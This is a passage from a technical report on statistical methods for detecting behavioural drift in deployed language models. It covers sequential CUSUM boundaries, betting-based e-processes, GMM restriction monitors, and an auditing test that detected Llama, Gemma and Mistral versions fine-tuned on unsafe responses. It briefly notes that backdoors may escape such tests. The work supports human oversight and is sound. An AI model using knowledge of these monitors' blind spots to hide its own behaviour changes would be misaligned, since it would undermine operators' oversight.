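Two of these conditions are hard to meet with logs. The false-alarm guarantee becomes exact only as the baseline grows, so monitoring for longer does not make up for a short baseline. The null hypothesis also requires the scores to remain stationary throughout monitoring, so a change in the traffic mix can trigger an alarm even if the model has not changed.

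The choice of H also limits what the monitor can detect. In a regression, a monitor that adds up plain residuals detects only changes that shift the average residual. In Example B, adding up only y − θc would miss offsetting changes in English and Swahili, so H should include the features z.

### Detection delay in Example A

With m = 1,000 hours, σ = 0.04, γ = 0 and c = 2.24, the boundary is

$$2.24\times0.04\times\sqrt{1000}\,\Bigl(1+\frac{k}{1000}\Bigr)=2.83+0.00283\,k.$$

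After a one-point rise at the start of monitoring, the sum grows by 0.01 an hour on its average path. It crosses when 0.01k = 2.83 + 0.00283k, at k ≈ 395 hours, or 16 days. Chance fluctuations give the delay a standard deviation of about 130 hours. For a change at hour k*, the same equation gives

$$\text{delay}\approx 395\,\Bigl(1+\frac{k^*}{1000}\Bigr)\text{ hours}.$$

A change at hour 1,000 therefore takes about 790 hours to detect, and one at hour 5,000 takes about 2,370. The boundary keeps widening while the model behaves normally, so the test statistic must move further to cross it after a later change.

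The boundary rises by 0.00283 an hour, so a shift of less than about 0.28 percentage points never crosses it on average, though it may still cross by chance. Quadrupling the baseline to 4,000 hours halves this limit but raises the starting height of the boundary. A one-point rise at the start would then take about 660 hours to detect instead of 395, though one at hour 5,000 would take about 1,490 instead of 2,370.

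An error in σ changes the false-alarm probability. If the operator ignores the correlation between hours and sets σ to 0.023, the boundary is about 0.58 times its correct value, and the probability of a false alarm over an unlimited run is about 39% instead of 5%.

### Choosing the horizon and the shape of the boundary

An unlimited run is convenient when nobody knows how long a model will remain in service, but it makes the monitor slower. Kurozumi (2016), in *Monitoring Parameter Constancy with Endogenous Regressors*, points out that a boundary designed for an unlimited run is too cautious when monitoring has a fixed end. For a horizon of κm records, the limiting process stops at u = κ/(1 + κ), so the constant becomes

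$$c_\kappa = c\,\Bigl(\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\Bigr)^{1/2-\gamma}.$$

In Example A, a horizon of 1,000 hours lowers the constant from 2.24 to 1.58 and the delay for an immediate change from 395 to 251 hours. Most of that gain disappears with a horizon of one year (8,760 hours), where the constant is 2.12 and the delay is 367 hours.

A larger γ lowers the boundary near the start and raises it later. Gösmann and colleagues list the constants for three values of γ, from which the other columns follow for a one-point rise in Example A with an unlimited horizon:

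| γ | Constant | Smallest shift that crosses on average | Delay, change at start | Delay, change at hour 1,000 | Delay, change at hour 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 0.28 points | 395 hours | 791 hours | 2,372 hours |
| 0.25 | 2.39 | 0.30 points | 254 hours | 737 hours | 2,480 hours |
| 0.45 | 2.80 | 0.35 points | 178 hours | 820 hours | 3,035 hours |

A moderate γ looks attractive here because γ = 0.25 detects an immediate change 141 hours sooner and a change at hour 5,000 only about 108 hours later. But a low early boundary relies on the Brownian approximation when S contains few records. In simulations of a regression with 100 baseline records, Gösmann and colleagues found that the standard monitor had false-alarm rates of 6.5%, 8.8% and 12.2% for the three values of γ, against a nominal 5%. Kirch and Tadjuidje Kamgaing suggest ignoring the first few records of the monitoring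 period, which does not affect the large-sample theory.

The shape of the boundary also determines when false alarms are most likely. With γ = 0, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.3% in the first 1,000 hours and 3.6% in the first year, and the remaining 1.4% comes later. *Sequential Testing with Uniformly Distributed Size* (Anatolyev and Kosenok, 2011) constructs boundaries that spread the probability evenly, so that every month of the run has the same chance of a false alarm. This requires a finite horizon. An even spread is sensible for an operator who has no idea when a change might come, but one who mainly fears a faulty release would rather accept more of the risk in the first weeks to detect an early change sooner.

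### Giving more weight to recent records

The standard sum includes every record since monitoring began. *Modified sequential change point procedures based on estimating functions* (Kirch and Weber, 2018) explains that the records from before a late change dilute the evidence from after it, and studies three alternatives to this sum.

The simplest monitoring statistic is a moving sum of the last h records. It responds to a late change the same way however long the monitor has been running, but it can only use evidence from h records. In Example A, the sum over a 200-hour window has a standard deviation of about 0.62. A one-point rise adds up to 2.0 to the sum, which is easy to see, but a rise of 0.28 points adds at most 0.56, which is too small to distinguish from noise. A modified version drops a constant fraction of the oldest monitoring records, so its window grows as monitoring continues.

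The third alternative, Page-CUSUM, computes the sum from every possible starting point and uses the largest. This helps if the ordinary sum has fallen before an upward change, because Page-CUSUM can measure the rise from the low point. Its statistic is never smaller than the ordinary one, because the beginning of monitoring is one of the starting points, and its constant is only about 1% higher (2.26 instead of 2.24). *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure* (2013) concludes that Page-CUSUM's delay is less sensitive to the date and size of the change.

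Gösmann and colleagues also try every starting point, but they compare the records after it with all the records before it, not just with the original baseline:

$$\hat E_m(k)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt m}\max_{0\le j<k}\,(k-j)\,\bigl|\bar Y_{1:m+j}-\bar Y_{m+j+1:m+k}\bigr|.$$

For γ = 0, the alarm condition is $\hat E_m(k)$ > 2.50(1 + k/m). Because of the higher constant, the average path in Example A takes 462 hours to cross the threshold after an immediate change, compared with 395 for the ordinary sum. These times don't account for error in the baseline mean, which this method reduces by using more data. In one simulated setting with 100 baseline records and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, it detected 62.8% of changes before the simulation ended, compared with 43.7% for Page-CUSUM and 42.4% for the ordinary sum. The older methods did slightly better for changes soon after the baseline.

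*TWIN* (Bastian and Kutta, 2025) reduces the delay for late changes much further in theory. It compares the mean of recent records with the mean of an equally long stretch from the start of the data, or of the whole baseline if that is longer, and does this for many different lengths. Short stretches get nearly as much weight as long ones after adjusting for their variance, so a large change can trigger an alarm after a few records. For a change of fixed size, the delay grows only with powers of the logarithm of the monitoring time, whereas the standard sum's delay grows in proportion to that time. The main theorem assumes independent records, but the paper extends the method to dependent ones and offers a self-normalized version.

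A cruder remedy, which needs only the standard formulas, is to reset the sum to zero every 1,000 hours but keep the original baseline. Nine runs cover a year, and giving each a false-alarm probability of 5%/9 keeps the total below 5% even if the runs are dependent. In Example A, the constant for each run is 2.12. On the average path, a one-point rise takes 365 hours to detect if it starts at a reset and at most about 900 hours otherwise. With one continuing sum over the year, a rise at hour 4,000 would take about 1,830 hours to detect.

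### Monitoring the over-identifying restrictions

The monitors so far mostly track parameters, but Example B also requires monitoring the three over-identifying restrictions. Published methods come close. Kurozumi describes earlier work by Xia, Guo and Zhao that builds a weighted cumulative sum from GMM estimates. His own method allows more moment conditions than parameters when estimating the baseline, but then sums only the plain residuals, so it does not monitor all the restrictions. The monitor below is derived from Kirch and Tadjuidje Kamgaing's theorem and is not a published test.

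Let g be the q moment functions, with V and M = Ω^(−1/2)V as in the derivation of the J statistic. Choose a q-by-(q − p) matrix N whose columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other and to the columns of M, the directions in which a change of parameters moves the moments. Then set

$$G=V'\Omega^{-1}g, \qquad H=N'\Omega^{-1/2}g.$$

Setting the baseline sum of G to zero gives the efficient GMM estimate, at least to the accuracy that matters here. Expanding the monitoring sum around the true parameter θ₀ gives

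$$S(m,k)\approx N'\Omega^{-1/2}\sum_{t=m+1}^{m+k}g(X_t,\theta_0)+k\,N'M\,(\hat\theta_m-\theta_0).$$

Since N′M = 0, the second term vanishes, so the error in the estimated parameters has no first-order effect. There remain q − p directions to monitor. The W₂ term in the limit theorem also vanishes.

This changes the constants. S/√m now behaves like q − p independent Brownian motions W(t) with t = k/m. Dividing by 1 + t turns each into a Brownian bridge in u = t/(1 + t), a random path that starts and ends at zero. The alarm condition for γ = 0 is

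$$\lVert S(m,k)\rVert > c\,\sqrt m\,\Bigl(1+\frac km\Bigr),$$

with c = 1.36 for one restriction and 1.75 for three at the 5% level. Anatolyev and Kosenok give the value for one restriction, 1.358, in their list of boundaries for the Brownian bridge. Using 2.24 instead would reduce the false-alarm probability to about 0.01% and slow detection for no good reason.

Kirch and Tadjuidje Kamgaing say that H may have fewer components than there are parameters, but in Example B, H has three components and there is only one parameter. Their stated conditions for the limit do not seem to use this restriction. They require a matrix that converts G to the dimension of H, and here that matrix is zero. A cautious operator can avoid the question by monitoring the three components separately, each at a third of the 5% level, with a constant of 1.55.

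In practice, the operator also estimates N, V and Ω from the baseline. The errors in these estimates shrink as the baseline grows and become negligible relative to the boundary. If the restrictions already fail in the baseline, the operator can subtract the baseline average of H from each new value of H, but this brings back the W₂ term and the larger ordinary constants.

Suppose Example B has a baseline of 2,000 independent tasks, and success in Swahili falls from 72% to 48% when monitoring starts. The standardized sum then moves by about 0.21 per task. The boundary starts at 1.75√2000 = 78, and the average path crosses it after about 450 tasks, 90 of them in Swahili.

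This monitor does not detect a uniform change in θ, so the operator also runs a second monitor with H = G and the ordinary constants. When nothing has changed, the two monitors are independent in large samples, like the W and O statistics for a single test, so each can again run at the 2.5% level.

### Monitoring many segments at once

An operator may want a separate monitor for each customer, language or type of request. Fifty independent monitors, each with a 5% false-alarm probability, would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction is to set each monitor's false-alarm probability to 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% even if the monitors are correlated. This raises the constant for an unlimited run from 2.24 to 3.48 and doubles the delay in detecting a one-point rise in Example A from 395 to about 790 hours.

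Segments are still worth monitoring separately, because an overall average dilutes local changes. Suppose the refusal rate rises by 10 percentage points for a customer who sends 2% of the traffic. The overall rate rises by only 0.2 points, too little to cross the boundary on average. If the customer's hourly series has a long-run standard deviation of 0.08, twice that of the overall series, a separate monitor detects the change after about 97 hours, even with the stricter constant.

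Combining segments works better when a change affects many of them together. *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, a Bank of England paper, develops a test based on the maximum of many cumulative sums. In simulations, the test usually improved on monitoring a single series if enough series changed at the same time. Applied to UK retail price inflation after 2001, it found a break that single-series methods would have missed. New model weights could plausibly affect many segments at once, but a broken template for one customer would not.

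### Dating the change after an alarm

The alarm comes later than the change, so the operator has to estimate when the change occurred. A standard estimate is the split that best separates the data into two levels:

$$\hat\jmath=\arg\max_{0\le j<k}\;\frac{(m+j)(k-j)}{m+k}\,\bigl(\bar Y_{1:m+j}-\bar Y_{m+j+1:m+k}\bigr)^2.$$

Right after an alarm, most of the data come from before the change, so the second average may be very noisy. Otto and Breitung propose an estimator for this situation that adds up the forecast errors backwards from the latest record, so that errors from after the change enter the sum first. They find it more accurate than the usual maximum-likelihood estimate when the change is near the end of the sample.

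Even with plenty of data before and after the shift, its date remains uncertain. A standard large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval of about 11(σ/δ)² records on either side for a shift of size δ. For a one-point rise in Example A, that is 176 hours, or about a week, on either side. If the operator edited the system prompt on Monday and the provider updated the model on Thursday, the refusal rate alone would not show which change caused the rise.

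An interval of this kind also treats the end of the sample as fixed, although the alarm determined when data collection stopped. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) addresses inference about the date of the change in this setting.

### Restarting the monitor

If a rollback after an alarm restored the old system, the old baseline is still valid and only the sum needs resetting before monitoring restarts. If the operator accepts the new behaviour, the monitor needs a new baseline.

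The software package described in *Sequential Change Detection in R* (2015) restarts its detector from the first record after an alarm. Gösmann and colleagues also collect a new baseline after each alarm. In one application, they monitored how the pound's exchange rate against the dollar related to those of the euro and the Swiss franc, using baselines of 20 trading days. Their method raised alarms on March 29, 2016, and on June 23, the day of the Brexit referendum. After a third baseline, it raised no more alarms before the data ended in December 2019.

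Collecting a new baseline leaves a gap in monitoring, which would last about six weeks for the 1,000 hours in Example A. Using the records from between the estimated change and the alarm as the baseline would avoid the gap, but it is risky because those records caused the alarm and so tend to exaggerate the shift. If the refusal rate rose by one point but chance made it look like 1.3 points, a baseline from those records would be too high, and the restarted monitor might later report a fall that never happened. A safer compromise is to run a temporary monitor with a short baseline and a finite horizon while collecting the full baseline.

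Each restart also brings a new chance of a false alarm. An operator who wants to keep the total probability below 5% can allow 2.5% for the first run, 1.25% for the second, and half as much for each run after that. The boundary then rises with every restart, so this approach suits a system that changes rarely. For a model that receives an accepted update every month, a separate false-alarm limit for each version is more practical.

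## Tests that remain valid whenever one stops

A boundary rule requires a curve fixed in advance, and its false-alarm probability is only approximate. Another family of tests treats monitoring as betting against the claim that nothing has changed. Under the right conditions, the bound these tests place on the false-alarm probability holds exactly at any sample size, and the operator can stop, continue or change strategy at any time.

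### Betting against the null hypothesis

Suppose the model refused exactly 4% of a class of requests before release, and the requests are independent. A bettor starts with one unit of wealth and chooses a stake λ before each record. The score Y then multiplies the wealth:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\bigl[1+\lambda_t\,(Y_t-0.04)\bigr].$$

If the refusal rate is still 4%, the factor in brackets averages one for any stake, so no strategy increases the wealth on average. Stakes between −1.04 and 25 keep the wealth nonnegative.

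Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often the wealth becomes large by luck:

$$\Pr\left(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\right)\le\alpha.$$

Suppose the bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and quits on first reaching 20. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were above 5%, the average final wealth would be above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible with fair bets. An alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

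A stake of 0.26 multiplies the wealth by 1.25 after a refusal and by 0.99 after an answer. If the refusal rate rises to 5% at the start, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.0012 per record, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 2,500 records. A one-sided 5% test on a sample fixed in advance needs about the same number of records for 80% power.

This stake is ideal only for a rise to exactly 5%. An operator who doesn't know the size of the change can divide the initial wealth equally among ten bettors with different stakes. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls this the method of mixtures. The total is never less than a tenth of what the best bettor would have had if it had started with all the wealth. If one of the ten uses a stake of 0.26, dividing the wealth adds at most about 1,900 records to the delay.

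Late changes are harder to detect because the bettor loses wealth while the refusal rate stays the same. After 10,000 records at a 4% refusal rate, a stake of 0.26 typically leaves a wealth of about 0.00001, and a rise to 5% then takes about 11,800 records to detect. The operator can instead reserve a twelfth of the initial wealth for a new bettor each month of the year. A bettor who starts just as the rate rises has to multiply that share by 240 to reach 20 times the initial wealth, which takes about 4,500 records.

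### What an e-process adds to a boundary rule

W is an e-process, a nonnegative running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most one at any stopping time. A stopping time is a moment chosen by a rule that uses only the records so far. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) warns that an expected value of at most one at each fixed time is not enough, because an analyst could wait for an unusually large value and stop there.

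Some boundary rules also allow monitoring forever, but an e-process lets the operator change the stake or start betting on a new feature before any record without recalculating a critical value. The wealth is also informative if monitoring ends for some outside reason. For example, if the wealth is 12, the chance of ever reaching that level without drift was at most one in 12.

Evidence from several monitors is easy to combine because e-values, the values of an e-process at a stopping time, can be averaged even if they depend on each other (Lindon 2026, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes*). Suppose an operator averages the wealth from 50 customers and raises an alarm when the average reaches 20. If only one customer is affected, that customer's wealth has to reach about 1,000, the same threshold as for a separate monitor with a false-alarm probability of 0.1%.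 If the change affects everyone, each customer's wealth only has to reach 20.

### Why an overall mean of zero is not enough

A bet is fair only if the quantity being bet on has a mean of zero given the past. Most moment conditions require only that the overall mean be zero, and the difference matters when observations are serially dependent.

Suppose a score is +1 or −1 and repeats the previous score with probability 0.9. Both values are equally common, so the score averages zero. A bettor who stakes half of the current wealth on repetition multiplies it by 1.5 nine times in ten and by 0.5 otherwise. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

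$$0.9\log 1.5+0.1\log 0.5\approx 0.296$$

per step, so the wealth passes 20 in about ten steps although nothing has drifted.

A betting rule that learns from recent records may bet on repetition automatically, even though few operators would do so deliberately. Always staking half of the wealth on +1 is also unsafe. Eight scores of +1 at the start raise the wealth to 25.6. Such a start has probability 0.5 × 0.9⁷, or 24%, compared with 0.4% if the scores were independent.

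The same problem arises in the earlier example, where the model refuses either every turn of a four-turn conversation or none. If the bettor treats turns as independent, the wealth is the fourth power of what it would be with one fair bet per conversation, so it reaches 20 when the fair wealth reaches only 2.1. With the stake of 0.26, this happens in more than 40% of runs that continue indefinitely without drift.

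No betting strategy can solve the problem if the null hypothesis is only that the scores are stationary with mean zero. That hypothesis allows a series of +1s and −1s in which each score repeats the previous one with probability arbitrarily close to one. Such a series has almost a 50% chance of being +1 throughout any given run. Since expected wealth under the null can be at most one, the wealth after an unbroken run of +1s can be at most 2, however long the run. To raise an alarm on such a run, a valid test needs a stronger moment condition or a limit on how long dependence lasts.

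### Betting on conditional moments

The conditional moments introduced earlier, such as E[S − r₀(P) | P, past] = 0, satisfy the stronger condition. They suit language models because a model usually samples each response anew given its full context. A refusal in one turn makes another more likely mainly by becoming part of the next prompt. If r₀ accounts for that context, the remaining error has a mean of zero given the past. The bettor can see the prompt before choosing the stake, so it can bet only on prompts from one customer or in one language.

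Clerico (2026), in *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses*, proves that simple bets are sufficient here. Let g be a vector of moments whose mean given the past is zero under the null hypothesis. For every e-process, there is a product of factors

$$1+\lambda_t'\,g_t,$$

with each λ chosen from past records, that is at least as large on every possible sequence of data. An operator therefore only has to choose the stakes well. The theorem also covers hypotheses in which the conditional mean lies anywhere in a convex set. To tolerate refusal rates up to 5%, for example, one can bet on Y − 0.05 with positive stakes.

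The drawback is that the condition must hold for every kind of prompt. If r₀ is 4% for a type of request that the model has always refused 5% of the time, the wealth reaches 20 after about 2,500 such requests even without any drift. A bettor who knew the time of day could also profit from the daily rhythm that Tschisgale and Wulff reported in a fixed version of GPT-4o.

These bets lead to an e-process version of the J test. In Example B, imagine a separate bettor for each possible θ, with wealth

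$$W_t(\theta)=\prod_{s\le t}\bigl[1+\lambda_s(\theta)'\,z_s\,(y_s-\theta c_s)\bigr].$$

The null hypothesis is that some θ makes the moments average zero given the past and the features. The smallest wealth over all θ cannot exceed the wealth at the true θ, so this minimum is an e-process. The test raises an alarm when the wealth is at least 20 for every candidate θ. If success in Swahili falls from 72% to 48% at the start, and stated confidence is always 0.80, the best possible stakes trigger the alarm after about 150 tasks. Stakes learned from the data would take longer. This version can also detect a uniform fall in θ partway through a run, because the bets can reverse after the fall. The J statistic can miss such a fall.

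*A Predictable E-Process for Anytime-Valid Overidentification Monitoring in GMM* (2026), a preprint, proposes another construction, which removes the parameter directions from the moments as data arrive and combines the result with a Gaussian mixture. In an illustration with annual US inflation data from 1975 to 2024, the e-process crosses its 5% threshold in 2023, while a J test recomputed on a growing window crosses much earlier. One short series cannot establish the false-alarm rate or show which date is right.

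### Sessions and blocks as units

When individual records are too dependent for fair bets, the operator can bet on groups of records. Lindon treats each cluster, such as all the outcomes from one user, as a single observation. Clusters must be independent, but the outcomes inside them can depend on each other in any way. If the outcomes follow a Gaussian linear model, the test is exact at every sample size. A second version uses ordinary cluster-robust standard errors and does not assume normality, but its guarantee is only asymptotic.

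Refusals are far from Gaussian. An exact alternative is to bet on each session's total deviation from the reference rate. This requires a maximum session length, so that the stake can be set small enough to keep the wealth from becoming negative. In the example of four-turn conversations, detecting a rise from 4% to 5% would take about 2,500 conversations, or 10,000 records.

Grouping also restricts when the operator can stop. Lindon's tests update only after each complete cluster, so if the operator stops because of something in an unfinished session, the expected wealth at that moment may exceed one. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) finds that the correction needed to restore full validity causes a logarithmic loss of evidence in large samples. The alarm at a wealth of 20 doesn't need this correction, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the wealth ever reaches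 20.

If there are no natural independent groups, one can cut the series into blocks and leave gaps between them. The justification uses the β-mixing coefficient β(a), which measures how much the past still affects the distribution of records a steps later. *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data* (2023) traces the basic idea to work by Bernstein in 1927. *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data* (2024) states the standard bound: treating b blocks separated by a records as independent changes any probability by at most (b − 1)β(a). A test on these blocks therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most

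$$\alpha+(b-1)\,\beta(a).$$

For the scores that repeat with probability 0.9, β(a) is 0.8ᵃ/2. With 1,000 blocks, a separation of 49 records keeps the extra error below one percentage point. The bound on this error grows with the number of blocks, so the separation would have to keep increasing in an endless run. In a real log, β is unknown, so the operator has to assume how fast it shrinks.

Even then, an exact test on blocks can be very slow. Suppose the operator in Example A bets on the average of every other day. The correlation between hours halves with each hour, so a day's gap makes the extra error negligible. But the stake has to allow for any daily average between 0 and 1. A one-point rise takes about 14 bets, or four weeks, to detect, while a one-point fall takes about 290 bets because the bettor must not go broke on a day when the model refuses everything.

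### Asymptotic versions

Asymptotic methods avoid such small stakes by estimating the variance instead of allowing for the worst possible score. They usually produce a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that should all contain the true mean with 95% probability. The test raises an alarm when an interval excludes the reference value. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) develops this approach for independent data and gives a corresponding asymptotic e-process.

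Asymptotic methods give a weaker guarantee than Ville's inequality does. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes them from exact methods that start only after m records. The exact methods keep to the stated error rate for that particular m, whereas an asymptotic method only approaches that rate as m grows.

Ge and Liu (2026), in *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory*, extend the approach to serially dependent data whose variability may change over time. With n records and an estimate $\hat\sigma$ of the long-run standard deviation, their interval is

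$$\bar Y_n\pm\hat\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{n\rho^2+1}{n^2\rho^2}\,\log\frac{n\rho^2+1}{\alpha^2}},$$

where the constant ρ determines the sample size at which the interval is most efficient. At that point its half-width is about 3.04 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single test, so it needs 2.4 times as much data for the same precision. In their simulations with moderate dependence, the approximation began to work after about 50 observations. They know of no finite-sample confidence sequence under equally general assumptions.

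Ge and Liu's variance estimator requires the mean to be stable, apart from changes that become negligible in the long run. A lasting drift violates this requirement, so an operator who keeps re-estimating the variance loses power as before. Ge and Liu also found a flaw in the earlier definition of an asymptotic confidence sequence, which required only that its width approach that of an exact one. They construct intervals that meet this definition, but the probability that these intervals contain the true mean at all times after the start falls to zero as the start is delayed. Their definition also requires the intervals to eventually contain the exact ones.

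Kutta and Shao (2026), in *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization*, use self-normalization instead. Their "three-block" method scales each interval by how much averages over shorter blocks differ from the overall average. They compared it with other methods on 2,000 simulated Gaussian series, starting at record 500 and checking every interval up to record 50,000. The table gives the percentage of series in which all intervals contained the true mean, and the median number of records needed for an interval of width 0.15:

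| Method | Coverage, independent | Records, independent | Coverage, correlation 0.6 | Records, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance formula for independent data | 95.1% | 1,594 | 23.5% | 1,588 |
| Estimated long-run variance | 93.1% | 1,443 | 93.3% | 7,396 |
| Three-block self-normalization | 94.8% | 2,284 | 94.8% | 13,177 |

Most of the increase in records is unavoidable. A correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring records makes the long-run variance four times as large as it would be for independent records, so any valid method needs about four times as much data. Self-normalization needs a further 78% more records than estimating the variance, and gives slightly better coverage. Kutta and Shao recommend it mainly for quantities such as quantiles, whose long-run variance is harder to estimate.

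### An auditing test for language models

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies betting to changes in language models. The test sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one, and scores both responses from 0 to 1. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two score distributions is at most a tolerance ε. This distance is the largest difference in average output that a neural network from a certain class can produce between the two sets of scores.

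For scores b and b′, each prompt multiplies the wealth by

$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where φ is a network trained on earlier batches to make the wealth grow. Under the null hypothesis the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is no more than $e^\varepsilon$. Dividing by 1 + ε would also be valid and would detect changes sooner. At ε = 0.076, the largest tolerance they tried in the toxicity tests, it would leave about 15 times as much wealth after 1,000 prompts.

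The first experiment set the tolerance for change to zero (ε = 0). Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on unsafe responses, saved ten versions of each, and measured toxicity with an automatic classifier. With up to 2,000 prompts per run and 48 runs per version, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that differed more from the original.

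To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself using different random seeds. In 24 runs per model with up to 4,000 prompts, their test gave one false alarm for Llama and none for Mistral or Gemma. A standard test of whether two samples have the same distribution, repeated after every batch of 25, gave two each for Llama and Gemma and none for Mistral. This agrees with theory, but four false alarms against one in 72 runs is weak evidence. Using the same prompts also made the two samples more alike, which probably lowered the standard test's error rate.

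Another experiment tested five versions of Llama fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. With the tolerance ε set to 0.0038, the estimated distance between two sampling settings of the same model, the test detected all five in every run. Detection became rarer as ε approached each version's estimated distance from the original. For one version, three of 24 runs raised an alarm at tolerances above that estimate. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms in 24 runs would occur about 12% of the time. The distance is hard to measure, because for the more altered models the estimate kept rising until the researchers had used the whole dataset.

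In a translation test, the tolerance was how much adding examples to the prompt changed Llama 3 8B's scores. The test distinguished Llama from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. With larger versions of both models, adding examples had a much greater effect, which raised the tolerance from about 0.0072 to 0.0604. The test found no difference between these models in ten runs of up to 600 prompts.

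The proof assumes that the pairs of scores are independent and identically distributed. The prompts came from fixed datasets, so independence is plausible if their order was random. A user log would not satisfy this assumption, because neighbouring prompts can come from the same conversation or concern the same news story. The method also requires continued access to the original model. Richter and colleagues warn that it is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger.

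### Boundary rules and e-processes compared

| Method | Assumptions | False-alarm guarantee | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary rule with a baseline | Stationary records with short memory | Approximate, improves with a longer baseline | Depends on the boundary's shape and the baseline's length |
| Bets on conditional moments | Known reference value given the prompt and the past | Exact | High if the stakes suit the change |
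| Bets on sessions | Independent sessions of limited length | Exact | One observation per session |
| Bets on separated blocks | Known limit on β, fixed number of blocks | Exact after adding (b − 1)β(a) | Low, because of gaps and small stakes |
| Asymptotic confidence sequence | Short memory, reliable scaling | Approximate, improves with a later start | Similar to a boundary rule |

An asymptotic confidence sequence is a boundary rule whose boundary has a particular shape. In Example A, suppose the operator knows that the refusal rate should be 4% and that the long-run standard deviation is 0.04. Ge and Liu's interval, tuned for 720 hours, detects a one-point rise in about 170 hours if the rise begins at the start of monitoring, and in about 1,000 hours if it begins at hour 5,000. A flat boundary on the sum of deviations, set for a one-year run, detects the rise in about 840 hours in both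 cases. The detection times differ because the two boundaries spread the risk of a false alarm differently over time.

The exact methods are most useful when the operator controls the prompts. Sending randomly chosen stored requests to the old and new versions makes independence a reasonable assumption, and the operator can stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20. For live traffic, a boundary rule on hourly averages is usually more practical, because unnoticed dependence between records can invalidate an e-process within a few steps. An operator can run both and allow each a false-alarm probability of 2.5%, which raises the wealth threshold from 20 to 40.

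## When the baseline is unknown or poorly measured

Every monitor described so far compares the log with a reference value, μ. An error in μ can look like drift, because the average of Y − μ differs from zero whether the refusal rate has changed or μ was wrong from the start.

### Where the reference value comes from

Sometimes a specification fixes the baseline. If a contract requires 99.5% of outputs to parse as JSON, the moment condition has no unknown parameter, so every new record helps to test it. The test then checks for compliance rather than drift, so a model that has always managed 99.2% will fail without having changed.

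More often, the operator measures the reference value before release. It is then the average of m baseline records and has a sampling error.

The hardest case is a behaviour that nobody scored. Suppose users complain in June that the model has started to flatter them. If the operator kept the responses from May, a judging model can score them now to supply the baseline. If the old version is still available, it can answer stored prompts, and the judging model can score those answers. Otherwise, the operator can only start a baseline in June, which will detect changes from June's behaviour, or test restrictions that need no reference value, such as equal rates of flattery in two languages.

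### Why the J test is empty when every score has its own mean

Tracking more scores does not remove the need for a baseline. If an operator treats the mean of each of q scores as a separate unknown parameter, the conditions are exactly identified, like those for the single refusal rate in the background section. GMM sets each mean to that score's observed average, so every fitted moment is zero and J is zero for any data.

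Comparing the log across time supplies the missing restrictions, as in the before-and-after test W. If the operator divides the log into B batches and requires each mean to be the same in all of them, there are Bq conditions but only q parameters, which leaves (B − 1)q restrictions. For example, three scores in ten daily batches give 27 restrictions.

Comparing across time also cancels any bias that stays constant, an advantage that Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) use in a medical setting in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. If a judge always overstates the refusal rate by half a percentage point, a rise from 4% to 5% appears as a rise from 4.5% to 5.5%, so the measured difference is still correct.

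### The error in an estimated baseline

After k new records without drift, the sum of their deviations from a baseline mean estimated on m records has a variance of about σ²k(1 + k/m), where σ² is the long-run variance. Noise in the new records contributes kσ². The baseline mean has a variance of about σ²/m, and the same error is repeated in all k deviations, which adds k²σ²/m.

Adding the two parts ignores the correlation between the last baseline records and the first new ones, but the resulting error is small when memory is short. In Example A with a baseline of 1,000 hours, ignoring this correlation changes the variance by less than 0.2%.

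An operator who treats the baseline as known leaves out the factor 1 + k/m. When the new data are as long as the baseline, a single 5% test then gives a false alarm 17% of the time. When they are three times as long, the rate is 33%. Continuous monitoring is also affected. In Example A, a flat boundary that would give a 5% false-alarm probability over a year with a known mean gives at least 47% with a mean estimated from 1,000 hours. (The boundaries in the section on continuous monitoring already include the factor.)

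Feng and colleagues note that many monitoring methods were designed for settings such as manufacturing, where the distribution before a change is known exactly. The betting tests and confidence sequences in the previous section also treat the reference as exact, even when the operator has only estimated it. A confidence sequence keeps narrowing around the true mean, so it eventually excludes a reference value that is even slightly wrong.

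Allowing for the baseline's error restores the false-alarm rate but not the lost precision. The standard error of the difference between the new and old averages is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac1k+\frac1m},$$

which never falls below σ/√m. In Example A, this minimum is 0.13 percentage points for a 1,000-hour baseline. A single 5% test would detect a shift of 0.2 points only about 35% of the time, even with unlimited new data. Bastian and Kutta likewise note that in many common procedures the length of the baseline limits sensitivity to small changes.

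### Evaluation prompts unlike production traffic

A long baseline does not help if its mix of prompts differs from the mix in production. In the earlier example, the model refuses 2% of a software company's requests and 10% of a public chatbot's. If the evaluation set contains equal numbers of each, the measured refusal rate is 6%. In production, the company sends three quarters of the requests, so the rate is 4%. With the standard boundary for Example A and a 1,000-hour baseline, the average path crosses the boundary about 165 hours after release, even though the model has behaved exactly as it did in testing.

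If the operator knows the production mix, it can reweight the evaluation results to match, which gives the correct 4% here. This works only for categories that the evaluation covered, and only if the model behaves the same on test prompts as on real ones.

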